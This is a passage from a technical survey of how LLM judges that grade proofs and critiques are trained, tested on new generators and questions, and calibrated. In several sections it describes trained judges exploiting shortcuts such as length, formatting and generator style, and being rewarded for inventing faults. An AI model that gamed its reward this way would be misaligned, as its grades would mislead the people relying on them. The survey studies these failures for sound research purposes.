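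Dekoninck and colleagues used GRPO with a simpler reward, based on whether the judge's verdict matched the human one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, R1-Qwen3-8B, on 1,733 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus and tested it on 292 proofs of other problems. A single verdict was right 70.7% of the time before training and 83.8% after. With the majority of five verdicts, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 88.1%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. They used the test proofs only once, for the final model, so they can't have tuned the training to them.

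Accuracy rose much less on 560 proofs of undergraduate problems from the Putnam, from 72.1% to 75.0%. Training removed about 45% of the judge's errors on problems like those it had trained on, but only about 10% on the Putnam proofs.

Part of the larger gain may come from shortcuts. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained a small classifier on numerical summaries of the problems and proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. It judged 75.3% of the test proofs correctly, more than Claude Sonnet 4's 70.6%, although it almost certainly didn't follow the arguments. A judge can learn that geometry proofs in the set are often wrong. It can also learn that proofs with a row of dashes between sections are more likely to be correct, because OpenAI's reasoning models use that format and wrote more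 correct proofs than the others.

Mahdavi and colleagues also tried a rule that rejects every proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts only proofs with dashes. It scored 65.1%. This is weaker evidence, since Dekoninck and colleagues report that only 36% of the test proofs are correct, so rejecting every proof would score 64%.

To find out what reinforcement learning teaches, Mahdavi and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, trained the larger model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same corpus and tested it in two ways. One test used 204 proofs from contests held in 2025. The other used 19 hard problems with known final answers. For each of these, the team collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so the topic of the problem gave no clue. The judge's verdict was the majority of five, and F1 combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic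 mean). All figures are percentages:

| Judge | Proof precision | Proof recall | Proof F1 | Final-answer precision | Final-answer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9 | 100.0 | 37.2 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| After training | 54.0 | 94.6 | 68.8 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Stricter prompt, no training | 57.6 | 87.1 | 69.3 | 64.9 | 15.5 |

Training greatly improved the results on proofs. On final-answer problems, precision rose by only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The low recall on these problems isn't necessarily a fault, because a solution can have the right answer and a poor proof. But a solution with the wrong answer can't be correct, so a better judge should have accepted fewer of these relative to solutions with the right answer. Since the set is balanced, we can calculate that training made the judge much stricter about both, cutting its acceptance rate from 67%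 to 17% for solutions with the right answer and from 44% to 10% for those with the wrong answer.

A judge that becomes stricter should normally gain precision even if it has learned no mathematics, because it should first stop accepting the solutions it was least sure about. Mahdavi and colleagues think their judge mainly learned to notice missing justifications and to set a more suitable standard. The last row of the table supports this, since the original model achieved almost the same results without any training when prompted to require rigorous justification of every step.

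Training improved the judge more than the stricter prompt did on a larger set of 429 proofs from ProofBench. F1 rose from 54.8 to 69.7 with training, while the original model with the stricter prompt scored 64.3. The judge may therefore have learned more than strictness.

The team also tried adding a marking scheme to the prompt during training. When both judges had a marking scheme in the test, the one trained without one did better on the 2025 contests (an F1 of 73.4 against 56.7) but worse on ProofBench (70.2 against 76.5). It is unclear whether training with or without a marking scheme is better for new problems.

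Mistakes in the reference grades become more harmful as a judge improves. Suppose graders are wrong about 5% of proofs, as Dekoninck and colleagues estimate, and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. A judge that is right 70% of the time disagrees with the reference grade on 32% of proofs, and the grader is wrong in about one in nine of those disagreements. For a judge that is right 88% of the time, the grader is wrong in more than one in four. When the grader is wrong, the reward pushes the judge away from the correct verdict. Mahdavi and colleagues decided against training the stronger GPT-OSS-120B on the corpus because of this noise in the grades.

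### Rewarding the reasons

Rewarding a judge only for its grade can also teach it to invent faults. Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in its third step and the mathematician gives it 0. The judge gets the full reward if it finds the gap and gives the proof 0, but also if it gives 0 after wrongly claiming that the first step divides by zero. If it finds the gap but calls it minor and gives the proof 0.5, it gets only half the reward it would get for inventing the fault.

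Shao and colleagues noticed this weakness and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to grade the analyses. They first trained a judge on grades alone and had mathematicians score the quality of its analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1. The mathematicians checked whether the faults in each analysis were real and whether they justified the score. The meta-verifier then learned to predict these quality scores, through the same kind of reinforcement learning as the judge. Finally, the team trained the judge again with the meta-verifier's quality score as an extra factor:

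$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times\left(1-|s'-s|\right)\times R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality score.

For the proof with the gap, the rewards might now look like this:

| Analysis | Score | Reward for the grade | Quality | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap and calls it fatal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
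| Invents a division by zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the gap but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

This works only if the meta-verifier is reliable. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. The meta-verifier can reject the claim about dividing by zero by looking only at the first step, while the judge had to search the whole proof. They later used the same idea to produce grades without human graders.

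On validation proofs, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier measured this quality, and its scores were part of the reward, so we would expect some increase even if the judge had only learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. A more convincing test would have mathematicians score analyses from before and after the change, without knowing which were which. Since the grades became no more accurate, the gain also matters only to people who use the analyses, as Shao and colleagues do when their generator revises its proofs in response to the faults the judge reports.

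The problem also arises outside proofs. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares the reasons that judges and people give when evaluating general responses. Training on verdicts alone improved the judge's agreement with human verdicts but made its reasons less consistent with human ones, by 4.0% on data like the training data and by 7.1% on a different dataset. Adding a reward for human-like reasons improved the judge's reasons and kept its verdicts about as good. Here too, a model (DeepSeek-R1) did the comparison, but it had human reasons to compare with.

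A meta-verifier can have the same advantage during training. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), it rewards each of the judge's analyses according to how well the analysis agrees with the expert's assessment of the proof. The trained judge was used in a pipeline that accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. This pipeline beat GPT-5.5 at judging new proofs, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

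*LeanPRM* (2026) rewards the judge for locating the wrong steps, without grading analyses. A 4-billion-parameter model reads a proof with numbered steps and labels each step correct or incorrect. The reward is the fraction of correct steps that it labels correct, multiplied by the fraction of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If a proof has eight correct steps and two incorrect ones, a judge that labels every step correct gets 80% of the labels right but receives a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A judge that finds one of the two errors and labels all eight correct steps correct receives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Labeling a correct step incorrect lowers the reward, but a judge can still be rewarded for identifying an incorrect step for a bad reason.

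This method requires knowing which steps are wrong. The training set has 10,264 proofs with formal versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A proof counts as correct if its Lean version passes the check and a model confirms that the ordinary-language steps match it. Checking proofs this way saves expert time, but it won't help with philosophical critiques, which have no formal version.

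Judging step by step also means that a single false alarm can lead the judge to reject a correct proof. When Mahdavi and colleagues prompted GPT-OSS-120B to judge each step separately and reject a proof if any step failed, precision on ProofBench rose from 73.6% to 89.4%, but recall fell from 78.5% to 36.4%. A low error rate per step is enough to cause such a fall. If a judge wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, a correct proof with 20 steps has a 36% chance of passing.

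### How much graded data each method used

The training sets differ in size by a factor of nearly 10,000:

| Judge | Graded items for training | Source of the grades |
|---|---|---|
| *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* | 262 or 343 critiques | Experts |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 1,733 proofs | Experts |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | About 3,000 proofs | Experts |
| *LeanPRM* | 10,264 proofs | Lean and a model |
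| Xu and colleagues | 2.5 million items | Existing datasets, known answers and planted errors |

If a rating takes 5 to 15 minutes, as it does for short LMCA items, 343 ratings take 29 to 86 hours, which is realistic for one expert. Even at 5 minutes each, 2.5 million ratings would take more than 200,000 hours, so a set of that size has to rely mainly on sources that need less expert time. Shao and colleagues needed expert time for two sets, one of scored proofs and one of scored analyses.

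These figures don't show which training method improves a judge most per graded item. For example, FARE-8B scored 55.7 on JudgeBench and J1-8B, a judge of similar size trained with reinforcement learning, scored 42.0, but the two also differ in their starting models and training data. A fair comparison would require training the same model on the same few thousand expert-graded proofs with each method, then having experts check each judge's grades and reasons.

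## New questions, new models and new wording

A judge that does better on test items after training may have learned to assess solutions, or it may have learned patterns in the dataset that tend to go with good grades, such as which model wrote the solution. Either will raise its score on test items from the same dataset, but only the ability to assess solutions is sure to help when the wording, the questions or the models writing the solutions change.

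### Grading by style

Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could do well on LMCA from style alone, because the model-written critiques in the dataset tend to be weak and the long critiques by its creators tend to be strong.

Suppose experts rate two human-written critiques of a text 0.8 and 0.5, and two model-written ones 0.1 each. A judge gives every human-written critique 0.7 and every model-written one 0.2, without following any of the arguments. Its only ranking mistake is to rate the two human-written critiques equally, so its weighted pairwise ranking error is 0.15/6 = 0.025. A judge that gives all four critiques the same rating has an error of 0.208.

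The judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* could have learned a similar shortcut, marking down model-written prose. After training, it no longer gave 0.9 or more to any of the worthless critiques in one test set, whether a model or a person had written them. The shortcut would explain the improvement on model-written critiques but not on human-written ones. However, the untrained model had scored only about four of the human-written critiques that high, so this is weak evidence that the judge learned more than the shortcut.

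The team also tested the judge on reworded critiques and on Mandarin translations. On the reworded critiques, the trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained model and gave ratings very close to those it gave the originals, so it can't simply have memorised phrases from the training critiques. But rewording hardly changed the untrained model's ratings either. That model probably didn't overrate weak critiques because of their exact wording, so a judge could pass this test and still rely on some other superficial cue.

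On two of the five divisions of the data, the trained judge ranked the Mandarin translations less accurately than the untrained model did. The team suspects that it stopped training too early. On the one division where it trained for longer, the error on translations was 0.0980 before training, 0.0835 after three passes through the data and 0.0547 after twelve, close to the 0.0532 for the English originals. But even the short training had helped with Mandarin on this division, so the result doesn't show that longer training would fix the two divisions where training made the judge worse.

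Some cues survive both rewording and translation. A long critique usually stays longer than a short one, and it still makes the same number of points in the same order. The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument open with the same sentence, but only one correctly identifies the premise that contains the "ought". A judge that relied on tone would struggle to tell them apart. However, the correct critique is more than three times as long, so a judge that preferred longer critiques would rank the pair correctly in any language.

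### Predicting grades from length and source

A simple control can show how much of a judge's score such cues could explain. We fit a formula on the training items alone to predict the expert's rating from a critique's length and whether a model wrote it. We then rank the test critiques by its predictions and calculate the same error as for the judge. If the formula does nearly as well as the judge, the judge's score is poor evidence that the judge follows arguments. If the formula does no better than random ratings, length and source can't explain the score. The control would take almost no work on LMCA, because the dataset's creators know where each critique came from, but *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* doesn't report one.

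*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) includes a similar control, which used 13 surface features of summaries to predict expert ratings. It used 1,280 summaries for training and 320 for testing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, the predictions scored 0.138 for coherence and zero or less for the other three criteria. Predictors that used the judges' internal activations scored at least 0.543 higher in every comparison, so they must have picked up much more than these 13 features.

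The result was much worse in *Style over Substance* (2026), which examines judges that compare two descriptions of the emotions in a video. In one part of the data, a predictor that used only length and one that used only the identity of the generator each scored 79.7 out of 100. Adding this part to the training set made it 35% larger but didn't improve the judge on pairs of similar length (65.2 against 65.6). On those pairs, judges with access to the video and sound also did no better than judges that had only the text.

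Even a slight preference for longer responses in the training data can have a large effect on a judge. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied reward models, which score responses during a generator's training. In all the datasets it examined, always choosing the longer response was only slightly more accurate than chance, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. It is therefore worth checking how a trained judge's scores vary with length, as well as how the reference grades do.

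If length predicts the grades, it can help to compare only solutions of similar length, but this may leave few pairs. *reWordBench* (2025) compared the responses chosen by two reward models, and only 100 to 250 pairs had lengths within three tokens of each other. With so few pairs, a win rate has a margin of error of 6 to 10 percentage points. In the *Style over Substance* data where length strongly predicted preferences, only one pair was close enough in length to use.

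Length can also be a legitimate sign of quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was better in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The researchers had annotators judge some pairs again after reversing which output was longer, but they warn that this can't fully separate a bias towards length from a preference for content. A longer output may contain more useful analysis, and shortening it may remove some of it.

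### New generators

Even a judge that ignores style may have trouble grading new generators, because their mistakes may be different. Singh and colleagues tested this with nine generators released between June 2024 and March 2025, each of which wrote 20 responses per question. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, the four generators they called weak were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the five they called strong were right 42% to 50% of the time. The strong generators are mostly newer, so training a judge on weak generators' responses and testing it on strong generators' responses is much like using an old judge to grade new models.

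The team trained judges from three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B. It trained each base model with SFT, with DPO and with a combination of the two, using analyses written by GPT-4o. For each combination of base model and method, it trained one judge on 70,000 pairs of responses from weak generators and another on 70,000 pairs from strong generators. Both responses in a pair come from the same generator, so the judge can't choose by recognising which generator wrote which. As on JudgeBench, the judge has to pick the right response in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

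Let $A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ be the accuracy on strong generators' responses of a judge trained on weak generators' responses, and define the other combinations in the same way. Singh and colleagues use two main measures:

$$\text{FutureProof}=A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})-A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}}),$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage}=A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})-A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}).$$

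FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it moves from old generators to new ones. RefreshAdvantage is how much better a judge trained on the new generators' responses does on those generators. These are the results on DeepScaleR, in percentage points, for questions that weren't in the training data:

| Base model | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 |
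| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT and DPO | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT and DPO | −3.5 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Mistral 24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT and DPO | −6.2 | 5.9 |

Every judge did worse on the strong generators' responses. Singh and colleagues conclude that trained judges generalise poorly to newer models, but the untrained base models also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse. The average loss was 3.6 points for the trained judges and 3.5 for the base models. Both sets of responses answer the same questions, so the judges probably did worse because strong generators' mistakes are harder to spot. FutureProof therefore mostly measures how much harder the new responses are to judge, and gives little evidence that the old training now hurts the judges.

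RefreshAdvantage avoids this problem because both judges grade the same responses. It averaged 4.1 points. The gains from SFT alone are small enough to be due to chance, since the test has only 2,500 pairs, but the judges trained with DPO or the combined method gained 4.0 to 7.6 points.

Still, out-of-date training gave Mistral 24B about four fifths of the improvement that up-to-date training did. On strong generators' responses, the model scored 38.0% without training, 65.2% after combined training on responses from weak generators, and 71.1% after the same training on responses from strong ones.

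Judges trained on strong generators' responses also did fairly well at judging weak generators' responses, scoring an average of 1.1 points lower than judges trained on those responses. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to philosophy, they scored slightly higher. RefreshAdvantage on that dataset was between 1.3 and 4.4 points, so up-to-date training data helped every judge, but less than it did on mathematics.

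### New questions

The same study also tested judges on new responses to the questions they had trained on. Of the 18 trained judges, 17 were less accurate on unseen DeepScaleR questions than on these familiar ones, and the average drop across all 18 was 4.9 points. This time, the untrained models' accuracy on the two sets of questions differed by at most 1.7 points, so the unseen questions weren't much harder, and most of the gap must come from training.

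A likely reason is that the judge has memorized something about the answer. The correct responses in a question's training pairs all end in the correct answer. If the judge has memorized that answer, it can check new responses against it, much as if it had a reference solution in its prompt.

We can combine the effects of new generators and new questions by averaging the nine judges trained on each set of responses. These are their average accuracies on strong generators' responses, as percentages:

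| Responses used in training | Unseen questions | Training questions |
|---|---|---|
| From weak generators | 50.9 | 53.9 |
| From strong generators | 55.0 | 60.1 |

Without training, the average was 31.6% on both sets of questions. A judge trained on old responses to the questions it was tested on did almost as well as one trained on current responses to other questions (53.9% against 55.0%). Developers of a benchmark whose questions never change could therefore train a judge on graded solutions to those questions, then test it on solutions from new generators. That test wouldn't show how well the judge grades other questions, but it wouldn't need to, because the judge would only be used on that benchmark.

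If a judge will grade new questions, researchers should split the data by question, so that all the solutions to a question are in either the training set or the test set. Suppose a dataset has three proofs of each problem, and we put each proof in the training set with a probability of 80%. For any proof in the test set, there is then a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one other proof of the same problem is in the training set. The test would therefore measure accuracy almost entirely on problems the judge had seen in training.

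The resulting error can be large. The Mistral 24B judge with combined training on strong generators' responses scored 81.3% on familiar questions and 71.1% on unseen ones, so dividing by solution would have hidden about a third of its failures. Dividing by solution can also hide differences between judges. When Mistral 24B was trained on weak generators' responses, DPO and the combined method scored 76.6% and 76.9% on familiar questions, but 68.6% and 71.4% on unseen ones.

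Dividing the data by question is still a fairly easy test if all the questions come from one dataset. Training improved Dekoninck and colleagues' proof judge much less on Putnam problems than on new problems like those it was trained on. A team that plans to use its judge on a new subject needs a test set from that subject, and should also use it to check any correction it applies to the judge's scores.

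### Keeping a judge up to date

When a new generator appears, the judge's developers need graded solutions from it to check whether the judge still works. If a judge's pass/fail verdicts are right about 85% of the time, 100 graded solutions measure its accuracy with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, and 300 reduce the margin to 4. A hundred solutions would therefore be enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but could easily miss a drop of the size that Singh and colleagues found. Rating 300 short LMCA critiques would take an expert 25 to 75 hours.

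It also helps to run the untrained base model on the same solutions. If the base model's accuracy falls as much as the trained judge's, the new solutions are probably just harder to grade. If only the trained judge gets worse, its training probably transfers poorly to the new generator's solutions.

Developers can then either retrain the judge from the base model or continue training the existing judge on the new solutions, which takes less computation. Singh and colleagues tried continued training with DPO. They took the judges trained on weak generators' responses and trained them for one pass through the strong generators' responses. These are the accuracies on strong generators' responses to unseen DeepScaleR questions:

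| Base model | Old judge | After continued training | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

In these figures, continued training achieved about half of the benefit of retraining for Llama and little or none for Ministral and Mistral. This contradicts Singh and colleagues, who write that continued training removes most of the benefit of retraining. The paper's chart actually shows how much continued training improved on the old judge, so the values near zero for Ministral and Mistral mean that it barely helped. A setting that let the judges move further from their starting point worked slightly better for Llama but left the other two less accurate than before.

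Continued training raised accuracy on familiar questions by 2.5 to 3.3 points for all three models. A team that split its data by solution would have thought the update had worked.

The comparison gives retraining an advantage, since the retrained judges had three passes through the new responses instead of one. Longer continued training might close the gap. Singh and colleagues also didn't test a judge trained from the start on old and new responses together, a natural choice for anyone who has kept their old graded solutions. With a training set of a few hundred expert-rated critiques, as in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the experts' time will probably cost far more than the computation, so there is little reason not to retrain on everything.

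## Calibrating scores and confidence

When a judge marks too high or too low, its developers can often calibrate its scores with a simple formula instead of retraining it. Calibration can also mean matching a judge's confidence to how often it is right.

A judge has *score calibration* if the critiques it scores 0.9 have an average expert rating of 0.9, and likewise for every other score. It has *confidence calibration* if it is right as often as its confidence implies. For example, if it is 90% sure of each of 100 verdicts, about 90 of them should be correct.

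A judge can have calibrated scores without calibrated confidence, or the reverse. For example, its marks may match the experts' on average while it reports 99% confidence in verdicts that are right 80% of the time. If the score is a probability that the solution is correct, the two kinds of calibration are the same. If it is a mark out of 7, we first have to decide how close to the expert's mark counts as right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 and count the judge as right when they differ by less than a set tolerance. They then use features such as a text's length and topic to train a classifier that predicts when a given judge will be right.

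### Perfect ranking with poor calibration

Suppose a judge gives the probability that each of five proofs is correct:

| Proof | Judge's probability | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | Yes | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.91 | No | 0.8281 |
| D | 0.75 | No | 0.5625 |
| E | 0.65 | No | 0.4225 |

Both correct proofs score higher than all three incorrect ones, so the ranking is perfect. But the average probability is 0.85, and only 40% of the proofs are correct.

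The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability and $o_i$ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for an incorrect one. Here it is 1.8157/5 = 0.363. A judge that gave every proof 0.4 would score 0.24, which is better, although it couldn't tell the proofs apart.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares probabilities with outcomes in groups, usually of width 0.1:

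$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where group *m* has $n_m$ items, an average probability of $\text{conf}_m$ and a share $\text{acc}_m$ of correct ones. Proofs A, B and C have an average probability of 0.95 and two of the three are correct, a gap of 0.283. D and E are each alone in a group, with gaps of 0.75 and 0.65. The ECE is (3 × 0.283 + 0.75 + 0.65)/5 = 0.45.

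If 40% of solutions are correct, a judge that always answers 0.4 has an ECE of 0, so a low ECE is not evidence that a judge is useful. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate good solutions from bad ones. A judge can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating, because expected squared error is lowest when it reports its actual confidence.

### How far judges' grades depart from the experts'

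Gonzalez and colleagues had seven judges grade the university-level proofs in QEDBench, which experts had graded from 0 to 1. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, with a pass mark of 0.9. These are the results for three of the judges:

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Verdicts that differ from the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 26% |
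| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 21% |

The whole-number percentages are calculated from the others. Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the best aligned on strictness because its pass rate is closest to the experts'. But the match is partly due to errors that cancel out, since DeepSeek-V3 passes many flawed proofs and fails many good ones. GPT-5.2 Pro passes slightly more proofs overall but agrees with the experts more often.

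A judge can also be too generous in one field and too harsh in another. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's grades were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30. In complex analysis, Grok 4's were 0.15 too low and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 too low, perhaps because the judges took off points for missing routine steps and the experts didn't. DeepSeek-V3's grades were as much as 0.20 too high in another field. Subtracting 0.20 from all its grades would make those in complex analysis 0.34 too low.

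Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. Its correlation with the experts changed only from 0.69 to 0.67, and its mean absolute error from 0.13 to 0.14. The researchers conclude that a judge's own standards largely override its instructions. This comparison is weak evidence for that, because the experts had graded with the other rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one perfectly would also have moved away from their grades.

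Differences between judges matter most when a team changes judges partway through a comparison. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a small model trained on different data. The paper's method raised the model's average mark on olympiad proofs from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7. The same three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Nemotron model) marked the proofs from every version, and the team averaged the three judges' marks. On 90 proofs that humans had also graded, this average correlated at 0.80 with the human grades.

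Suppose instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked one version's proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro the other's, and that one judge scored the same work 0.3 points higher than the other. That difference is larger than the 0.18-point gain, so it could make the better version look worse or more than double its apparent advantage, depending on which judge marked which version.

A team that has to replace its judge can have the old and new judges grade the same few hundred solutions. This measures the shift in scores without any expert grades, though it doesn't show which judge's scores are closer to the ones experts would give.

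### Where a judge's confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for it as a number from 0 to 100. We can also run the judge several times and count how often it reaches the same verdict, or read the probability it assigns to the token for its verdict. If we can access the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, we can train a small predictor on them to estimate its confidence.

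Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on the 350 pairs of responses in JudgeBench. They obtained stated confidence and the level of agreement between ten runs for all 14, and token probabilities for eight. These are the ECEs for five of them, with the accuracy from the test of stated confidence:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probabilities |
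|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Most of the models were overconfident, and the less accurate ones generally had larger calibration errors. Repeating the judgment helped DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-4.1 it produced a confidence estimate even higher than the model's stated confidence. A judge that misunderstands a question may make the same mistake ten times, so agreement between its runs doesn't show that it is right.

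The sizes of these errors are doubtful. Six of the 14 models were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two responses. Tian and colleagues don't explain this. JudgeBench usually counts a judge as right only if it picks the right response in both orders, which would explain the low figures. If they followed that rule, they compared the judge's confidence in one verdict with its chance of being right twice, which would exaggerate the overconfidence.

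*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found smaller errors on JudgeBench. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge was right 64.4% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.145. The two studies used different prompts, so the scoring may not fully explain the difference. Both found that stated confidence was usually too high.

Radharapu and colleagues also trained *linear probes* on the activations of eight judges. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and the team limits the sum to between 0 and 1:

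$$\hat p=w\cdot h+b.$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at the last token, taken from a layer that is near the middle in most of the models. The team fitted *w* and *b* by minimising the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts that it knew to be right or wrong. The probe needs only one run of the judge, about a tenth of the computation of ten runs.

These are the ECEs for Qwen 32B:

| Test | Stated | Ten runs | Probe |
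|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the probe's training datasets (correctness tasks) | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe did best on JudgeBench and on new items similar to its training items, and worst on RewardBench, where this judge was right 93.8% of the time. A probe trained on harder items gives confidence that is too low on easy ones. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe on RewardBench for all eight judges. It probably did well there because a judge that nearly always states high confidence will look well calibrated on a test where it is nearly always right.

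The probes helped much less with identifying wrong verdicts. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Averaged over seven judges on JudgeBench, the AUROC was 61.6% for the probes, 60.4% for stated confidence and 52.5% for token probabilities. The low figure for token probabilities may be partly because these judges write an analysis before the verdict. The analysis has usually settled the verdict already, so the token's probability may be close to 1 whether the verdict is right or wrong.

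The probes therefore mainly corrected the scale of the confidence. They were trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts, while the stated confidence was not adjusted. Fitting a simple correction to the stated confidence on the same verdicts might have achieved much of the improvement in ECE without access to the activations.

### Three ways to correct scores

Suppose we have six proofs with marks from both a judge and an expert. The last three columns show the judge's marks after different corrections:

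| Judge | Expert | Constant shift | Isotonic regression | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.67 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.67 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.67 | 7 | 7 |

A *constant shift* subtracts the judge's average error from every mark. The judge's marks average 4.5 and the expert's average 3.17, so we subtract 1.33. This removes the bias, but the mean absolute error stays at 1.33. The judge marked only some of the weaker proofs too high, and the shift makes its correct marks for the best proofs too low.

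*Isotonic regression* finds the conversion with the smallest squared error among those that never give a lower result for a higher score. We put the proofs in order of the judge's marks and look for places where the expert's marks fall. The expert gave 3 to the second proof and 1 to the third, so we replace both marks with their average, 2. The next mark is also 2, so the marks no longer fall, and we convert a 3, 4 or 5 from this judge to a 2.

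*Quantile matching* sorts the two lists of marks separately and pairs them by position, so the judge's lowest mark becomes the expert's lowest, and so on. In general, a score *j* becomes

$$g(j)=F_H^{-1}\bigl(F_J(j)\bigr),$$

where $F_J(j)$ is the share of the judge's scores at or below *j*, and $F_H^{-1}$ gives the human score at the same position in the human list.

Quantile matching ignores which expert mark belongs to which proof, so it would give even a random judge a realistic spread of marks. If experts give an average of 5 to the proofs that a noisy judge marks 7, isotonic regression converts the 7 to about 5, while quantile matching may leave it at 7. Isotonic regression is therefore better for predicting the expert's grade for a particular solution, and quantile matching is better for reproducing the overall distribution of grades, such as the share of proofs that get full marks.

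None of these corrections can reverse the order of two solutions. A constant shift preserves the ranking unless we clip marks at the ends of the scale. The other two can create ties, as isotonic regression does for the middle three proofs here. Only a correction that differs between groups can reverse the order. If we subtract 0.3 from grades in combinatorics and add 0.1 in complex analysis, a complex analysis proof can overtake a combinatorics proof.

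The number of graded solutions needed depends on how noisy the judge is. If its errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 points out of 7, about the same as o3's on ProofBench, we can estimate a constant shift to within about 0.5 points from 25 graded solutions and to within 0.24 from 100. Isotonic regression estimates an average for each score, so we need roughly 200 solutions for a margin of 0.5 points at each of the eight scores from 0 to 7, or more if some scores are rare.

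*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 corrections to judges' scores on five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. The judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models. Quantile matching ranked first overall and reduced the typical mean absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points. For the methods that update as new ratings arrive, the error after 100 ratings was typically about 9% above the lowest it reached at any point, and after 200 it was 5% to 6% above. Using every available rating was about as good as stopping at 200.

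On average, the corrections closed 84% of the gap in mean absolute error between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5. That makes a cheaper judge more attractive if the priority is small errors. But the typical rank correlation with human ratings didn't change, so a small judge that ranks solutions poorly will still do so after correction.

The corrections worked least well on BiGGen Bench, which has a separate rubric for each task. One formula can't correct the scores on every task if a 4 from the judge corresponds to a human 3 on some tasks and a human 5 on others.

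### When a correction comes from another domain

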